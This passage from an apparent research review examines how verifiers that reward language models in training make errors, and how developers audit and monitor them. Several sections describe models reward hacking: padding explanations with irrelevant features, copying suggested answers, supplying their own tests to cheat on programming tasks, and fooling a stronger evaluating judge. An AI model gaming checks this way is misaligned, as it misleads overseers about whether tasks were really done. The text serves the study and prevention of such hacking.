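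Measuring completeness requires a separate sample of correct responses. If a verifier accepts 93% of 300 independent correct responses, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. That margin is too wide to distinguish Qwen-Math's checker from Math-Verify on mathematics, where their recall differed by one point.

### Testing the test set

A verifier can score well because the test set is too easy. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened the test sets in *VerifierBench* for this problem. The benchmark contains 222 tasks in which an AI agent calls software tools, changes the state of a simulated system or edits code. Its 4,993 test cases include reference solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks on the verifier.

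One of their checks runs three trivial verifiers on the test set. One that accepts everything must fail on the wrong solutions, one that rejects everything must fail on the correct ones, and one that accepts only the reference solution must fail on the valid alternatives. If the third makes no mistakes, the test set contains no correct solution that differs from the reference, so it can't measure how well a verifier recognises equivalent answers.

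Mutation testing checks whether a test set covers a verifier's rules. A developer disables or alters one rule in a working verifier, and if no verdict changes, the test set isn't testing that rule. Yin and colleagues tried 1,410 combinations of task and alteration, and the final test sets detected the alteration every time. For a mathematical checker, a developer could disable the rule that ignores the order of elements in a set. If no verdict changes, the test set needs a case such as the response {2, 1} for the reference {1, 2}.

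The other four checks are comparing the existing verifier's verdicts with the labels, repeating each run to see whether the verdict changes, recording which version gave each verdict, and looking for identical inputs with opposite labels. Opposite labels would reveal a case like "10 cm", where the right verdict depends on a question that the verifier isn't given.

The screening removed 45 of the 267 source tasks (17%) because the benchmarks they came from had faults. In 35 tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In five, the answer key conflicted with the task's rules about default values. In three software-repair tasks, the program misread some test output and gave full credit when no tests had been counted. The last two tasks counted a failed browser launch as a pass and gave different verdicts on the same solution.

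### How well do models write verifiers?

Yin and colleagues then asked 19 models to write a verifier for each task without seeing the test cases. Their main score, J in percentage points averaged over tasks, ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest. Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting wrong solutions (79% to 96%) than at accepting correct ones (21% to 70%).

In the records for nine models, 88% to 96% of all false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. One banking verifier rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless, allowed query. The agent had never seen its verifier accept a complete correct solution.

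Testing a verifier on a single known-correct solution would expose one that rejects everything, but not one that accepts only solutions like the agent's own. In eight of the 16 faulty verifiers that Yin and colleagues examined in detail, the agent had tested only solutions that its own unjustified rule allowed. A developer should therefore also test correct solutions that differ in something the task leaves open, such as which file a repair changes.

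These tasks are harder to check than most mathematical answers. On average, verifiers accepted 79% of correct solutions for tool calls, 40% for code and 28% for tasks involving a system's state. The tool-call figure is probably the closest guide to answer checking, because the verifier mainly compares names and values.

### Changing the input or the subject

*VerifyBench* tests language models as verifiers, so it is useful for choosing the second verifier in a hybrid. It contains 3,989 university-level or competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one response from the model QwQ-32B. About 45% of the responses are correct. Because all the responses come from QwQ-32B, the benchmark can't show how a verifier handles another model's style.

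Li and colleagues varied whether the verifier received only the boxed answer or the whole response, and whether its output was limited to 8 tokens or about 4,000. The input made little difference to the best specialised verifier, xVerify-9B-C. With 8 tokens of output, it judged 89.1% of responses correctly from the boxed answer and 91.0% from the whole response. The output limit mattered far more for judges that reason before deciding. On whole responses, general-verifier and Qwen3-14B returned no valid verdicts with 8 tokens, but judged 79.0% and 91.1% correctly with the longer limit.

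The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are exactly swapped between the short-output and long-output results, which looks like a transcription error.

Accuracy in one subject was a poor guide to accuracy in another. General-verifier judged 94.3% of physics responses correctly but only 68.8% of mathematics responses. For xVerify-9B-C, the figures were 94.0% and 82.8%. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to limited generalisation, but the subjects also differ in difficulty and answer type, so the gaps don't prove that the verifiers learned something specific to physics. Whatever the cause, developers have to test a verifier on mathematics if they plan to use it there.

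### Can a test before training predict what happens during it?

A verifier's accuracy on fixed responses is only a rough guide to its value in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. In another study, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. That study involved no training, but its results suggest that a verifier might reject a smaller share of wrong responses as the model it trains improves.

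The advance audit of MBPP tests described earlier predicted where false acceptances would occur. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) also tried to predict the type of failure. They needed a task with an exact true reward, so they used access rules that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role. The model had to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. A program could check all 124,416 combinations of feature values and calculate exactly which features mattered.

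They then degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and audited each version on prepared explanations, some of them padded with irrelevant features. The audit had two measures:

- **Selection error** is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counted as half an error.
- **Bias** is whether the verifier gives explanations more or less reward than they deserve on average.

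A short pilot run also measured the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed, since the model learns nothing from the other steps. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model whose true reward was 0.731 before training. Where there were two runs, it gives their average.

| Degraded verifier | Selection error | Bias | Steps with differing rewards | True reward after training | Outcome |
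|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact verifier) | 0% | none | 88% | 0.871 | Improved |
| Checks that the cited features suffice, ignoring padding | 20.9% | too high | 60% | 0.653 | Hacked |
| Checks only for missing features | 19.3% | too high | 50% | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Checks only the decision | 45.3% | too high | 9% | 0.714 | Starved |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 19.2% | too low | 100% | 0.663 | Diluted |
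| Confuses similar features | 3.6% | too high | 93% | 0.825 | Harmless |
| Uses rules with one missing | 6.6% | too low | 93% | 0.858 | Harmless |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 9.0% | too low | 83% | 0.865 | Harmless |

In the hacked runs, the model learned to pad its explanations, which cited an average of 7.4 to 8.6 of the ten features by the end of training. In the starved run, nearly every response stated the right decision and received the same reward. In the diluted runs, noise weakened the signal without favouring any trick. Selection errors below 10% did little harm. At about 20%, the bias distinguished the hacked runs from the diluted ones.

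The audit behind these figures was made after the runs had finished, so it was not a true prediction. A repeat of the experiment used different software, another model family and several training setups. The four outcomes recurred, and the verifier that ignored padding did harm in all ten of its new runs. But the loss in true reward ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. The audit therefore predicts the type of failure better than its size.

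The audit carries over to mathematics only in part. Most answer checkers return only 0 or 1, and if correctness is also all-or-nothing, selection error equals (1 − J)/2, or 7.5% for the verifier with a J of 0.85. The audit then adds only the bias to what J already shows, and neither J nor the bias would have identified the "python" exploit while it was still rare. The audit of access rules worked because the prepared explanations included padding, the trick the model later learned. Whoever designs a mathematical audit must likewise guess which shortcuts the model could learn.

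The pilot is easier to apply elsewhere, because any GRPO run records how often the verdicts within a group differ. About 65% of Xin's groups of eight had identical verdicts, although a perfect verifier would also produce many such groups on very easy or very hard questions.

### Monitoring with a more trusted verifier

The training record alone can't reveal false acceptances. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases in which the verifier accepts the same responses. In one, all of them are correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same record in both cases. More logging doesn't help unless it adds information about correctness.

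A developer can get that information by sending a random sample of accepted responses to a slower verifier, a stronger model or a person. Checking 100 accepted responses every 50 steps would usually cover under 1% of a run's output. If none were wrong, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of accepted responses that are wrong. A training reward that keeps rising while the trusted score on the same responses stalls or falls is a warning sign. Rechecking a sample of rejected responses, as Cai and colleagues do with about 10% of them for their forward correction, shows whether the rate of false rejections is changing too.

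The trusted labels can also improve training. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model learned arithmetic from a reward that it could earn by copying a suggested answer. The reward rose to 0.959 while accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8%. Checking about 5% of the responses (1,288 of 25,600) and using the results to correct the other rewards gave an accuracy of 98.1%, almost the same as checking them all. Replacing 5% of the rewards with trusted ones without correcting the others left accuracy at 32.0%. Setting up the reward model took another 4,096 labels, which reduces the saving.

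Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which accepted responses to check when the budget is limited. They trained models that could cheat on programming tasks by supplying their own tests. Their method starts with the groups with the fewest passing responses, because GRPO gives those responses the largest advantage. In a group of 16, the only response to pass has more than twice the advantage it would have if four passed. A response caught cheating is penalised with a lower reward than an ordinary failure receives.

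On LeetCode problems, this reduced cheating from about a quarter of responses to nearly zero within about ten training steps. With the same penalty and budget rule, checking groups in random order left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training and used about twice as many checks. A developer still needs a random sample to measure the overall error rate, because a sample that favours groups with few passes is not representative.

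Occasional trusted rewards may not be enough once an exploit is common. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker every ten steps, training was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but they had to use the checker every two steps to prevent collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger. The trusted verifier can fail too. In one creative-writing study in the survey, models trained against a reasoning judge learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them.

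### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They propose reporting the items below.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The verifier's name, version, extraction settings and verdict rate | Two settings of one library disagreed on half of the same answers |
| How finely a judge grades, and its output limit | Some judges return no verdict if the limit is too short |
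| The grader used for the final evaluation, named separately | The same method can score differently under another grader |
| FPR and the false rejection rate, or J, with an interval, on the model's own responses at the start and end of training | Error rates can change as the model learns |
| The pattern of errors, with false acceptances and false rejections tested separately | Errors with similar rates can delay learning or destroy it |
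| Results of attacks on any language model verifier | A judge can do well on ordinary responses and still accept text with no answer |
| The share of invalid responses | A response that was cut off is different from a wrong answer |
| A trusted reward beside the training reward | The training reward can rise while correctness falls |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best one | The best checkpoint hides a later collapse |
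| Success over several attempts as well as one | Training can improve one and reduce the other |
| Several runs, or the variation between them | Several central findings rest on a single run |
| Evidence of healthy training other than entropy, which measures how varied the outputs are | Varied outputs can still be wrong |
| Results for more than one model family | Families respond differently to the same errors |
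| Comparison runs that reward random responses or correct formatting | Random rewards alone raised one model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points |
| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for memorised questions | A model may have seen older questions in training |
| Results by problem and by category | In one study, models lost 21.6% of problems and gained 0.7% while average accuracy held steady or rose |
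| For training without reference answers, the accuracy of the rewards as well as of the guessed answers | In one study, only 37% of the guessed answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were |
| Checked reference answers | Errors affected 62% of a sample of database questions |
| Whether examples copied from another model were filtered by true reward | Two of six models learned to cheat after training on examples of which only 1.2% contained cheating |
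| All verdicts and code | Other researchers can then regrade the responses |

The protocol calls for an interval around the error rates but doesn't specify how to calculate it. The usual formula treats every response as independent, so the interval is too narrow when the sample includes several responses per question. Xin instead resampled whole groups, which keeps responses to the same question together.

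The item on model families matters because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, and Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more flipped rewards than Llama-3.1-8B. On a task where models could overwrite the tests, two Qwen models started cheating after training on examples that included cheating, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly did. Results from Qwen models may therefore understate the harm from random errors and overstate the risk of cheating in some other families.
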